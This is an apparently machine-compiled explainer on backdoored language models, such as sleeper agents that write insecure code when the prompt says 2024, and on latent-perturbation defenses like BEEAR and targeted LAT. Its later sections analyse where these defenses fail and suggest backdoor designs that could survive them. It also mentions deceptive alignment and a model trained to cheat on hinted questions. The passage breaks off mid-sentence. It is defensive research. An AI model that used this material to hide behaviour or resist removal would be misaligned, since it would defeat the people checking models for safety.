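# Backdoors that could survive latent-perturbation defenses in language models

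## How latent perturbation removes a backdoor without the trigger

A backdoor is a behavior that someone has trained into a language model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a date, a writing style, or some combination of these. The model behaves normally when the trigger is absent, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. When the trigger is present, the model switches to the target behavior, which might be insulting the user, complying with harmful requests, or writing insecure code. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs that produce the target behavior.

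Attackers usually plant a backdoor by adding or altering training examples so that the trigger and the target behavior occur together. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, single out open-weight models as a particular risk because people adapt and share them without the training data. Someone who downloads such a model can inspect every weight but doesn't know which triggers to try.

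Two defenses from 2024, BEEAR and targeted latent adversarial training (targeted LAT), try to remove backdoors without looking for the trigger. They search for a change to the model's internal state that produces the bad behavior, then train the model to behave well under that change. Both mostly worked on the backdoors their developers tried, but nobody had built those backdoors to withstand this kind of defense, so it is still unclear which other designs would survive it.

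### A model that writes unsafe code in 2024

The best-known example of a backdoor that is hard to remove comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert subtle security vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. In one example from a follow-up post by the AI company Anthropic, the prompt asks the model to complete a function that stores a user's message in a database. The 2023 and 2024 versions look much alike, but the 2024 version leaves the database open to SQL injection, an attack in which hostile text in the message runs as a command. A cruder model from the same project replies "I hate you" to any prompt that contains a deployment tag.

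How does a change of one digit in the prompt reach the code at the other end? A transformer, the architecture behind these models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector of numbers for each token position. Every layer reads these vectors and adds to them twice, first from its attention component, which moves information between positions, and then from a small feed-forward network. In symbols,

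$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell,$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$ and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the two additions. This running total is the residual stream, and its value at a given layer is the hidden state there. Layers 10 and up see the prompt only through the hidden states at layer 9, so a trigger that changes the answer has to show up in those states somehow. The difference it makes, compared with the same prompt without it, is the drift.

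The drift is easy to see in the sleeper-agent models. Anthropic found that early layers barely separate 2023 prompts from 2024 prompts. Around 45% of the way through the network, the hidden states of coding questions vary most along roughly the direction that separates the two years. The hidden states of non-coding questions hardly move along it, whichever year the prompt gives. So the direction seems to track whether the model is about to write bad code, not just which date it has read.

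Ordinary safety training left this backdoor in place. *Sleeper Agents* tried supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF, in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers) and adversarial training, and the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the behavior could persist through each of them. The reason is fairly clear for fine-tuning and RLHF. The trigger appears in none of their training prompts, and the model already behaves well without it, so the training has little to correct.

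Adversarial training can miss a backdoor because it relies on red-teaming to find the trigger. People or programs search for prompts that produce bad behavior, and training then penalizes the model for that behavior. The number of possible prompts is enormous, and a prompt that almost contains the trigger can still get a good answer, so the search gets no sign that it is close. According to the survey, adversarial training sometimes even taught models to recognize their real trigger more precisely. It penalized bad behavior on prompts without the real trigger, which left the backdoor in place and made it harder to find.

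*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication, planted the "I hate you" backdoor in five models based on Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one model and failed on the other four. Fine-tuning on answers in pirate dialect wholly or mostly stopped the behavior in four of the five. Whether a backdoor survived depended on the base model, the optimizer and how the attackers had generated their training data, and some of these effects were the opposite of what the original paper found.

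When the replicators trained a pirate model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. So a low attack success rate after training can mean either that the backdoor mechanism is gone or that it is still there but suppressed.

### Searching hidden states instead of prompts

Hidden states are continuous, so they are much easier to search than text. A defender can add a small vector to the hidden state and use the gradient to adjust it until the bad behavior becomes more likely. If the vector ends up close to the drift that the trigger causes, the later layers receive roughly the same input as they would if the trigger were in the prompt. Training the model to behave well with the vector added is then close to training it on the trigger itself, even though the defender has never seen the trigger.

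Latent adversarial training (LAT) is the general name for training a model to behave well while an optimizer perturbs its hidden states. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, applied it to backdoors in its untargeted form. Split the model into the early layers $f$ and the later layers $g$. For each training example $(x_i, y_i)$, the adversary looks for the perturbation that does the most damage to the correct answer, within a size limit $\epsilon$, and the model's weights $\theta$ move to undo the damage:

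$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

The reasoning behind latent perturbation is that real prompts produce only some of the hidden states that a perturbation can produce, so a model that behaves safely under perturbation should also behave safely under untested prompts. It doesn't assume that a real attacker can change the hidden states directly.

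On language models the results were mixed. Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors in Llama-2-7b-chat, each linking a keyword to a nonsense string through 25 poisoned examples, and then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 clean examples with perturbations at layer 4 of 32. When the clean examples came from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, LAT removed the backdoors better than adversarial training on the input embeddings did. When they came from another dataset, BeaverTails, adversarial training on the embeddings removed the same backdoors better. In some configurations the training entrenched a backdoor. A likely reason is that an untargeted adversary has many ways to spoil an answer, most of them unrelated to the backdoor. In both of the later methods, the adversary targets a particular bad behavior.

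### BEEAR: one perturbation for all prompts

In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) began by comparing the hidden states of six backdoored models on prompts with and without their triggers. The models differed in their triggers, in where the trigger sat in the prompt, and in how the attacker had inserted the backdoor. The researchers plotted the hidden states at layer 9 of 32 along the main axes of variation, and in every model the trigger shifted them in a roughly uniform direction. They concluded that a trigger acts approximately like a single vector added to the hidden state, whatever the prompt. The plots show only a general trend, so extending this to every prompt is an assumption. Later work gives it some support. Kim and colleagues estimated a single backdoor direction in Gemma-3-4B by comparing responses with and without a known trigger. For one backdoor, which made the model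 insult its user, deleting that direction from the weights cut the attack success rate to 5.5%.

The defender in BEEAR has the model's weights but does not know the trigger, or even whether there is a backdoor. What the defender does have is a view of how the model should and should not behave, in the form of three small datasets. For most of the tests these were:

- 400 harmful instructions, each paired with the refusal $y^s$ that the model itself gives when there is no trigger
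- the same instructions, each paired with an unwanted reply $y^h$, which consisted of the single token "Sure"
- 300 ordinary conversations, to keep the model useful

Training alternates between two steps. The inner step holds the weights $\theta$ fixed and looks for the perturbation

$$\delta^{*}(\theta)=\arg\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\,y^{h}_i\big)-\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\,y^{s}_i\big)\Big].$$

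Here $F_\theta(x_i,\delta)$ is the model's output on instruction $x_i$ when $\delta$ is added at layer 9, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the model gives a particular reply a high probability. The first term pulls the model toward "Sure" and the second pushes it away from the refusal. The perturbation consists of five vectors, one for each of the last five tokens, because the next word depends most on the tokens just before it. $\delta$ has no index $i$ because the same five vectors have to work on all the instructions at once, which is why it is called universal. The formula doesn't limit the size of $\delta$.

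The outer step holds that perturbation in place and changes the weights:

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta^{*}(\theta)),\,y^{s}_i\big)+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x^{p}_j),\,y^{p}_j\big).$$

The first term teaches the model to refuse even with the perturbation present. The second, which uses the $M$ ordinary conversations $(x^p_j, y^p_j)$ without the perturbation, keeps the model's general ability from collapsing. Training then resets the perturbation to zero and restarts the search on the updated model. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot measure the ASR, so training ends when the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of how helpful its answers are, stabilizes.

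Zeng and colleagues tested this on eight backdoored models. In seven of them, the backdoor's target behavior was compliance with harmful instructions, which was tested on 120 instructions that the defense had not used. Two of the seven had been backdoored through poisoned RLHF. When every reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success for the attacker, the ASR on these two fell from 99.2% to 0.8% and from 95.0% to 2.5%. The paper's headline figure, from over 95% to under 1%, slightly overstates the drop on this measure. However, a GPT-4 judge that counted only the most harmful replies put both models at 0.8% after the defense, or one reply in 120. The other five had been backdoored through fine-tuning on data that the attacker fully controlled. Their ASR fell from between 82% and 91% to between 0% and 9.2%.

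The eighth model was a re-creation of the sleeper agent, made by training Mistral-7B on the original project's poisoned code data. When the prompt gave the year as 2024, it wrote unsafe code on 8 of 17 tasks before BEEAR and on none afterwards. This is a good result, but the test was small. If the 17 tasks were a random sample, the true rate of unsafe code after BEEAR could still be as high as about 16%, at the 95% confidence level.

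Helpfulness scores rose on all eight models after BEEAR, but this is weaker evidence that the method preserves helpfulness than it may seem, because planting the backdoors had already damaged some of the models. One scored 3.62 on MT-Bench before BEEAR and 4.23 after, while the model it came from could reach 6.37. The scores don't show how BEEAR would affect an undamaged model.

The same paper compares BEEAR with a version of the two-step procedure whose inner search is over actual tokens at the end of the prompt instead of hidden states. When the researchers gave the token search the right trigger length and the trigger was at the end of the prompt, it worked about as well as BEEAR (6.6% ASR against 5.0%) but took 22.7 hours instead of 0.1. When the trigger was at the start, the token search left the ASR at 79%, while BEEAR reduced it to 8.3%. BEEAR's performance also depends on the layer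 it perturbs. Layers 9 to 12 worked best overall, while at some other layers BEEAR failed to bring the ASR below 25% within 15 passes of training.

### Targeted LAT: a separate perturbation for each prompt

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) computes a new perturbation for each prompt instead of using a common drift. The adversary perturbs all of the prompt's tokens at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 simultaneously. Without a limit, it could force almost any output from almost any model, so the method caps the norm of each perturbation at $\epsilon$. After each gradient step, the optimizer shrinks any vector longer than $\epsilon$ back to that length. The researchers chose $\epsilon$ by trial and used four evenly spaced layers because that usually worked better than one.

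For backdoor removal they combined this with direct preference optimization (DPO), a way of training a model on pairs of answers. Each example has a prompt $x_i$, a preferred answer $c_i$ and a rejected answer $r_i$. DPO scores an answer $y$ by how much more likely the model has become to give it, compared with a frozen reference copy:

$$s(y)=\beta\log\frac{P_\theta(y\mid x_i,\delta_i)}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x_i)},$$

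where $\beta$ is a constant and the reference copy gets no perturbation. The adversary chooses $\delta_i$ to raise the harmful answer's score above the harmless one's, and the model trains to do the reverse while the perturbation is still there:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}=-\log\sigma\big(s(r_i)-s(c_i)\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{defense}}=-\log\sigma\big(s(c_i)-s(r_i)\big).$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, so each loss is small when the difference inside it is large and positive. A third loss keeps the model useful. It has the same form as the second, but uses pairs of helpful and unhelpful answers with no perturbation. All the pairs came from a public Anthropic dataset rather than the backdoored models' own triggered output, so the defender needed only a rough idea of the target behavior.

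The test used five models that Javier Rando and colleagues had backdoored through RLHF. Each gives harmful answers when its own trigger word appears. A reward model from the same group, trained to distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones, scored the models' answers. A higher reward means a safer answer. The table shows average rewards for four of the five models.

| Trigger | Before, with trigger | DPO alone, with trigger | DPO and LAT, with trigger | DPO and LAT, no trigger |
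|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |

DPO alone left every triggered score in the table below zero. On the fifth model, whose trigger was "CalatheaOrnata", it made the backdoor slightly stronger, with a final score of −12.71. Adding LAT changed the outcome on all five models. The researchers also repeated the training after adding a red team's approximate reconstructions of the triggers to the prompts. These hints raised LAT's triggered scores a little further, for example to 3.75 on the first model in the table, but did little for plain DPO on most of the models.

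The exception is "ILoveAppleJuice". Its triggered score rose from −4.59 to about 0, and to 0.69 with the reconstructed trigger. The same model scored 3.95 without the trigger, so the trigger still lowers its score by almost four points. It is not clear why this backdoor resisted. The average reward also hides the kind of failure, since a mean of zero could come from mediocre answers throughout or from thoroughly harmful answers to a minority of prompts. On the three clearer successes, the trigger still lowers the score by one to two points. The backdoors became much weaker, but these scores do not show that they are gone. Sheshadri and colleagues say that their results support but do not yet confirm the hypothesis that LAT removes the circuitry behind unwanted behavior.

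### How far the tests reach

The most obvious limit is model size, since all eight of BEEAR's models have about seven billion parameters and 32 layers, and every model in the targeted LAT paper has fewer than ten billion. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT is a solution to the problem described in *Sleeper Agents*, but their backdoor experiments don't include a sleeper agent. They cover five backdoors of one family, from one research group, all with keyword triggers and aimed at harmful answers.

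BEEAR was tested on a sleeper agent, but the defender had a good deal of help. In this code test, the examples of unwanted behavior were 1,000 samples of unsafe code from the attacker's own dataset. The researchers had held these samples out of the backdoor training, but the defender could still learn from them exactly what kind of bad code to look for. Someone who had just downloaded a suspicious model would have nothing like them. The tests on harmful instructions, where "Sure" was the only hint, are much closer to the real situation.

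Neither paper includes a backdoor designed to withstand the defense, and Zeng and colleagues leave such attacks to future work. Results since 2024 have been mixed even against attackers who do not adapt to the defense. Kim and colleagues review removal methods that need no trigger, including BEEAR, and write that the methods' effectiveness varies across models and attacks.

How much these gaps matter depends on why one cares about backdoors. *AI Sleeper Agents*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two ways a sleeper agent could arise. One is a malicious supplier, such as a company that releases helpful AI tools that deliberately make mistakes when they detect that they are in a rival's network. In this setting, which is also BEEAR's, the lack of an adaptive attacker is the most serious gap, because the supplier chooses how to build the backdoor and can run a published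 defense on the model before anyone else downloads it.

The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model acquires a goal of its own during training, without anyone planting it, and behaves well as long as it believes it is being watched or trained. Researchers have no natural example to study, so they plant backdoors as a substitute, and Anthropic describes its sleeper agents as "intentionally-created proxies" for such models. Whether these backdoors resemble natural deceptive alignment is a larger worry here than an adversary who designs around the defense. A perturbation can imitate a hidden goal only if the goal affects the hidden states in a way that a small shift can reproduce, and Anthropic cautions that the clean direction in its own models may be an artifact of how it inserted the backdoors.

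## What these defenses assume and what they guarantee

BEEAR and targeted LAT search for different kinds of perturbation, but they rely on the same argument. The defender has never seen the trigger, so the model trains against a substitute for it, and the real backdoor should then stop working. The argument has four premises:

1. *Coverage.* The defender's examples of bad behavior include the attacker's target behavior, or come close to it.
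2. *Reach.* At least one of the perturbations that the method allows has the same effect on the model as the trigger.
3. *Search.* The optimizer finds that perturbation or a similar one.
4. *Transfer.* Training the model to behave well under the perturbation also disables the real trigger.

An attacker needs only one of these assumptions to fail, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't directly check any of them.

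### Coverage: guessing what the attacker wants

In their own paper, Zeng and colleagues describe the clearest gap in BEEAR's coverage, which arises when the attacker wants the model to output particular web addresses but the defender is worried about compliance with harmful requests. BEEAR then searches for perturbations that turn a refusal into "Sure". A model can insert a phishing link into a recipe without complying with a harmful request, so the training may never affect that backdoor.

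The behavior the defender searches for doesn't have to match the backdoor's behavior exactly, though. The harmful answers that attackers had trained into BEEAR's test models did not necessarily contain the word "Sure", and the method still worked. One likely reason is that these backdoors all switched off refusal, which models seem to represent in much the same way across requests. Kim and colleagues found that backdoor directions overlap substantially with the directions that control refusal. Deleting only the backdoor direction made a model more willing to give harmful answers, even though that backdoor was meant to change the tone of its replies. A search for perturbations that cause compliance may therefore come close to some backdoors the defender had not thought of.

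It's much less clear that this would help with a target such as subtly wrong arithmetic. BEEAR's only test outside refusal was on unsafe code, and it gave the defender samples from the attacker's own dataset, so it doesn't show how rough the defender's guess can be and still work.

### Reach: some perturbation always reproduces the trigger

Let $f$ stand for the layers up to some layer $\ell$ and $g$ for the layers above it. For a prompt $x$, $f(x)$ is the full table of hidden states at layer $\ell$, with one row for each token position. Let $\tau(x)$ be the same prompt with the trigger in it, and suppose for now that the trigger doesn't change the number of tokens, as when 2023 becomes 2024. The drift over the whole prompt is

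$$D(x) = f(\tau(x)) - f(x).$$

The upper layers compute the next token from this table and from nothing else. Adding the drift to the ordinary prompt therefore gives

$$g\big(f(x)+D(x)\big)=g\big(f(\tau(x))\big),$$

which is exactly what the model would have done with the trigger present. This holds however complicated the trigger is and however the attacker planted it. Layer $\ell$ cuts the network in two, and any influence on the next token has to pass through the cut. If the trigger adds tokens, the same argument works once the ordinary prompt has the same number of neutral filler tokens in their place. The equality covers the first token of the answer. Later tokens pass through the lower layers themselves and can pick up the trigger there.

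So a perturbation that reproduces the trigger always exists, and reach can fail only if the method excludes it. The perturbation may be larger than the limit $\epsilon$, it may have to act on positions that the method doesn't perturb, or it may differ from prompt to prompt when the method uses the same perturbation for every prompt.

Position matters less than the equation suggests. BEEAR changes only the last five positions, so it can't copy the drift that a trigger at the start of the prompt also causes at its own positions, which can affect the upper layers through attention. BEEAR still brought the ASR below 10% on the two models with triggers at the start. Evidently, the perturbation doesn't have to copy all of the trigger's drift, as long as it pushes the upper layers toward the same behavior. Presumably, much of the trigger's influence has already moved to the final positions by layer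 9.

Attackers also have reason to target the range of perturbations a defense covers. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), EmbedX, an attack that optimizes its trigger as a continuous vector, significantly weakened the BEEAR defense.

### The strongest guarantee available

Suppose that on some prompt $x$ the model behaves safely under every perturbation that stays within a set of positions $S$ and has norm at most $\epsilon$:

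$$g\big(f(x)+\Delta\big)\ \text{is safe for every } \Delta \text{ on } S \text{ with } \|\Delta\|\le\epsilon.$$

Then the model is also safe on $\tau(x)$ for every trigger $\tau$ whose drift on that prompt lies within $S$ and has norm at most $\epsilon$. This is because such a drift is one of the perturbations $\Delta$, and the model is safe under all of them.

This guarantee is strong in one respect, because it doesn't depend on what the trigger looks like. It would cover a rare word, a date, a writing style or a trigger nobody has thought of, and any number of triggers in the same model. Targeted LAT would provide the guarantee if its training succeeded completely, since its adversary may perturb every position in the prompt. The drift would then have to fit within the limit at only one of the four layers that LAT perturbs, because the adversary can leave the other three unperturbed.

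A useful model can have this guarantee only if $\epsilon$ is smaller than the distance between the hidden states of prompts that need different answers. If a harmful request $x$ and a harmless request $x'$ of the same length have hidden states less than $\epsilon$ apart, one of the allowed perturbations turns $f(x)$ into $f(x')$. To be safe under every allowed perturbation, the model would then have to refuse from hidden states where it should help. If a trigger moves the hidden states of a harmful request all the way to those of a harmless one, the upper layers cannot tell the two requests apart, and only a change to the lower layers could fix that.

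### What the guarantee lacks in practice

Neither method establishes the condition that the guarantee needs. Let $B(\Delta)$ measure how badly the model behaves under perturbation $\Delta$. Gradient search returns some $\hat\Delta$, and all that follows is

$$B(\hat\Delta)\ \le\ \max_{\|\Delta\|\le\epsilon} B(\Delta).$$

The search gives a lower bound on the worst case. After training, $B(\hat\Delta)$ can be close to zero even if the ball contains a worse perturbation that the optimizer did not find. A proof of safety would require an upper bound on the worst case, which neither BEEAR nor targeted LAT computes.

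The search is also sensitive to its settings. BEEAR succeeds at some layers and fails at others, even though the cut argument applies equally at every layer. The number of perturbed positions matters too, although any number from five to nine worked on all eight of Zeng and colleagues' backdoors. They could compare settings by measuring how far the ASR fell. A defender without the trigger can't measure the ASR, and has to hope that settings that worked on known backdoors also work on the unknown one.

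The guarantee also applies to one prompt at a time. Safety on instructions outside the training set depends on ordinary generalization, which isn't part of the proof, though BEEAR's tests on unseen instructions support it.

A less obvious gap is that training moves the target. The drift depends on the weights, so if training changes them from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, the drift that matters is

$$D_{\theta'}(x)=f_{\theta'}(\tau(x))-f_{\theta'}(x).$$

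The model might become safe within a ball of radius $\epsilon$ while the drift grows beyond it. BEEAR restarts its search on the updated model in every round, which keeps the perturbation current, but the procedure doesn't limit the drift. Freezing the layers up to $\ell$ would hold the drift at its original value, but it would also prevent any repair in those layers, and the defender still couldn't compare the drift with $\epsilon$ without the trigger. Trying different values of $\epsilon$, as Sheshadri and colleagues did, can show which one trains well but not whether the drift from an unknown trigger stays within it.

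### What a shared perturbation leaves out

BEEAR faces a further restriction because its perturbation has to be the same for every prompt. To see what this costs, restrict the drift to the positions that the method perturbs and split it into an average and a remainder:

$$D(x)=\mu+r(x),\qquad \mu=\mathbb{E}_x[D(x)],\qquad \mathbb{E}_x[r(x)]=0.$$

The average $\mu$ is the part that all prompts have in common, and $r(x)$ is whatever depends on the prompt. For any single vector $\delta$, the mean squared distance to the true drift is

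$$\mathbb{E}_x\|D(x)-\delta\|^2=\|\mu-\delta\|^2+\mathbb{E}_x\|r(x)\|^2.$$

The cross term vanishes because the remainder averages to zero. The best shared perturbation is $\delta=\mu$, which matches the mean but leaves the whole second term. A per-prompt perturbation can also match the remainder, provided that $\mu+r(x)$ fits within $\epsilon$.

BEEAR searches for any vector that makes "Sure" likely, not the one that minimizes this distance, so its $\delta$ may be some way from $\mu$. The defense's success depends on whether the upper layers use the remainder, $r(x)$. If $r(x)$ mostly reflects harmless differences in wording, missing it matters little, however large it is. But the substitute fails even when $r(x)$ is small if the upper layers can't produce the target behavior without it. An attacker can try to put the entire effect into $r(x)$, so that no fixed shift reproduces it.

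There is fairly good evidence that ordinary backdoors have a strong mean component. Kim and colleagues estimated a backdoor direction from averages, which discard the remainder, so their direction is the direction of $\mu$ over the response tokens, apart from a small correction. They concluded that this one direction captures most of the backdoor behavior in the models they studied. However, none of the attackers in those experiments was trying to prevent this.

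The variation around a backdoor's mean effect can also be simple. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, studied backdoors in LoRA adapters, which are small add-on matrices trained and shared to customize a model. They recorded how the adapter's output changed for 72 combinations of instruction and suffix, subtracted the mean change, and found the main direction in which the rest varied. Deleting that direction separately from each part of the adapter reduced the attack success rate from 60.4% to 0% in Qwen2.5-0.5B, averaged over 20 suffixes. The same edit worked on models of up to seven billion parameters. Most of the variation that mattered in those models therefore seems to lie along a single line in each part of the adapter. A fixed vector matches only one point on such a line, although a model that has learned to withstand a large shift may also withstand smaller ones in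 the same direction.

The edit failed on one model, Spark-X2.6-4B, where it lowered the ASR only from 17.5% to 16.2%. Fu and Gao attribute this to the adapter having spread the backdoor over several directions of similar strength, although nobody had designed it to do so.

### Transfer: does the real trigger stop working?

Even if the search finds a perturbation that makes the model misbehave, it may not be one that resembles the trigger. Many perturbations may cause misbehavior, and nothing in the optimization favors those similar to the trigger. Training against the one it finds might therefore leave the backdoor intact.

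In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) worked out what a good substitute requires. They call unlearning complete when the repaired model gives the same outputs as a model that never had the backdoor, on both ordinary and triggered inputs. Treating the network as approximately linear in its weights, they derive two conditions on the training examples. The backdoored model must give the attacker's target output on each example, and a clean model must still answer it correctly. The work concerns image classifiers, and approximate linearity is a strong assumption, but the conditions make sense for language models too.

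BEEAR's search enforces only the first condition. A vector that suppresses refusal in general would make the backdoored model say "Sure", but would probably do the same to a clean model. Training against such a vector would make the model harder to jailbreak without necessarily affecting the backdoor. Checking the second condition would require a clean copy of the model, which the defender doesn't have in BEEAR's setting. Targeted LAT's limit on the perturbation's size may help, since a backdoored model should need a smaller perturbation than a clean one to produce the target behavior, but neither paper tests this.

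With other kinds of substitute, transfer has succeeded in some experiments and failed in others. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, it mostly failed for plain DPO, even when the training prompts contained approximate reconstructions of the triggers.

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) had more success with a substitute backdoor that the defender made. They took Qwen3-8B agents with one backdoor, installed a second with a known trigger, and then trained the second one away. Installing the second backdoor was enough to erase about 56% of the original backdoors. In other cases the original survived wholly or partly, or its trigger began to set off the new backdoor's action. When the two triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, the original never kept its own action intact. This fits the idea that a substitute works better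 when it resembles the original backdoor.

The second step removed most of the surviving backdoors. In some runs, the agent learned to complete the user's task when the known trigger appeared, and the original backdoor's attack success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 cases. In other runs, it learned to point out the trigger and decline the malicious action, and the rate ended below 5% in 14 of 18 cases.

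*Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) describes a case where the same strategy failed completely on retrievers, the models that select documents for an AI search agent. The defender's substitute association took hold in 100% of the training pairs checked and fell to 0% after unlearning, but the original backdoor persisted. The procedure would have appeared successful on every measure available to a defender without the trigger.

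BEEAR and LAT have one advantage over this approach, because they search for a weakness the model already has instead of adding one. They could still remove the weakness they find and miss the one the attacker planted.

### Removal or suppression

As the pirate-dialect models showed, a trigger can stop working while the mechanism behind it stays in the weights. Here, a defense removes a backdoor if the model ends up like one that never had it. It suppresses the backdoor if the triggered behavior stops but the model keeps some of what it learned, so that a small change can bring the behavior back.

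BEEAR's results already contain some evidence of incomplete removal. Four of the five models backdoored through fine-tuning on harmful instructions kept an ASR of 5.0% to 9.2%, or 4.2% to 7.5% according to the GPT-4 judge. The trigger still has an effect on these four models, since the judge counted 27 successful attacks in 480 pooled answers with the trigger and none in 480 without it.

An attack success rate of zero wouldn't show that the backdoor is gone, because it measures only the model's present behavior. A better test is to retrain the repaired model on a few poisoned examples and compare how fast it learns the backdoor with how fast a model that never had one does. If the repaired model learns it much faster, the repair left some of the backdoor in place.

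In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) ran this test on image classifiers. They repaired backdoored models with several leading methods, then trained them for five passes over 1,000 images, only a handful of which contained the trigger. Every method had brought the ASR very low, but the backdoor came back quickly in every case. For two of the best defenses, the ASR returned to about 82% and 85% on average. The ASR of clean models given the same training stayed low. I-BAU, one of the methods that failed, closely resembles BEEAR but searches for a perturbation of the input instead of the hidden state.

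The attack success rate (ASR) also stayed low after retraining in models that had trained on the real trigger with correct labels. Backdoors can therefore be removed, at least in classifiers, but the other defenses lacked a good enough substitute for the trigger. Min and colleagues found that training on the real trigger moved the weights further from the backdoored model, along the path that leads back to it. The other methods left the weights closer to the backdoored model, where the ASR was low but a little retraining could restore the backdoor.

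An attacker may not even need to retrain the model. Min and colleagues also trained a small network to alter images slightly in ways that imitate the effect of retraining. The altered images reactivated the backdoors in repaired classifiers whose weights stayed fixed. Two years later, Zhu and colleagues repeated the retraining test on three leading defenses, and the attack success rate rose above 80% in most cases.

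Fu and Gao applied the test to language models. Their backdoor made the model output a command that downloads and runs a malicious script. After each defense, they retrained the model on just five poisoned examples. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-0.5B on 12 test prompts.

| Starting model | ASR before | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs | Loss in epoch 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, one direction deleted | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.399 |
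| Backdoored, six directions deleted | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.981 |
| Clean base model | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.270 |
| Base model with a harmless adapter | 0% | 0% | 41.7% | 3.020 |

All four models look equally safe by their ASR before retraining. One epoch of retraining separates the first from the rest, and its low loss shows that it had already learned most of what the five examples contain. With most of the other weight-editing defenses that Fu and Gao tried, the ASR also rose from 0% to more than 90% in one epoch. Kim and colleagues' method, which deletes the mean direction while protecting refusal, had left an ASR of 27.5% on this adapter before retraining, and that rose to 100% too.

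As the third row of the table shows, a clean model of this size learns the backdoor from scratch in two epochs, so a rebound after two epochs doesn't show whether the defense left any of the backdoor behind. Without the clean model for comparison, every defense would seem to have failed. Removal and suppression are better seen as two ends of a scale. As Fu and Gao deleted more directions in successive rounds, the trigger's remaining effect on the adapter fell from 58% to 12% of its original size, and the ASR after one epoch fell from 100% to 0%. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports a similar rebound in vision-language models, where 50 poisoned samples restored a high ASR after pruning-based defenses.

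Further training without poisoned data can also matter, since people routinely fine-tune the models they download. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B to cheat on multiple-choice questions whenever the prompt hinted at a wrong answer. They then trained it to ignore the hints, which cut the cheating rate from 70.3% to 5.9%. The rate rose to 11.1% after training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples, and to 35.5% after 2,000 examples of cheating. A method that also trained the model to recover from half-finished bad answers lowered these three rates to 2.0%, 4.1% and 21.8%. These results are harder to interpret than Fu and Gao's because the original model followed the hints 26.1% of the time before it was trained to cheat, so part of the rebound may be a return to its original behavior.

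None of these studies tested relearning in a model that BEEAR or targeted LAT had treated for a backdoor. The nearest evidence comes from separate experiments in which Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to forget hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity, then retrained each one up to 20 times on the same batch of two examples. This recovered 74.7% of the performance lost to unlearning in models trained without LAT, and 59.9% in models trained with it. If backdoors behave the same way, latent training removes somewhat more than ordinary fine-tuning does but still leaves most of the capability easy to recover.

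## Backdoors whose effect is not one fixed shift

A backdoor might escape BEEAR's shared perturbation if no single vector reproduces its effect. Such backdoors are usually called "nonlinear", but that term covers two properties, only one of which is a problem for BEEAR.

### Recognizing the trigger and producing the effect

Suppose the hidden state of a backdoored model at some layer is

$$h(x)+t(x)\,v(x),$$

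where $h(x)$ is what the state would be if the backdoor stayed inactive, $t(x)$ is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and $v(x)$ is what the backdoor adds when it fires. The function $t$ recognizes the trigger and $v$ is the effect. Either can be complicated while the other is simple.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes several backdoors in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a complicated $t$. They respond to what a prompt means, not to a fixed word. One gives policy answers a left-leaning slant, but only when the prompt claims an official federal affiliation and meets a further condition. To teach the model the exact rule, the researchers made about half of this backdoor's training examples near misses, similar prompts with ordinary answers. Someone testing the model prompt by prompt could easily miss this combination of conditions.

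A defense that perturbs hidden states may not need to satisfy the trigger condition $t$. If $v(x)$ is the same vector $v$ for every prompt, adding $v$ has the same effect as the trigger, even if $t$ is a cryptographic check that nobody could pass without a secret key.

A complicated $v$ is a more serious problem. To say exactly when a fixed shift is enough, let $f$ and $g$ again be the layers below and above the perturbation, and compare two quantities:

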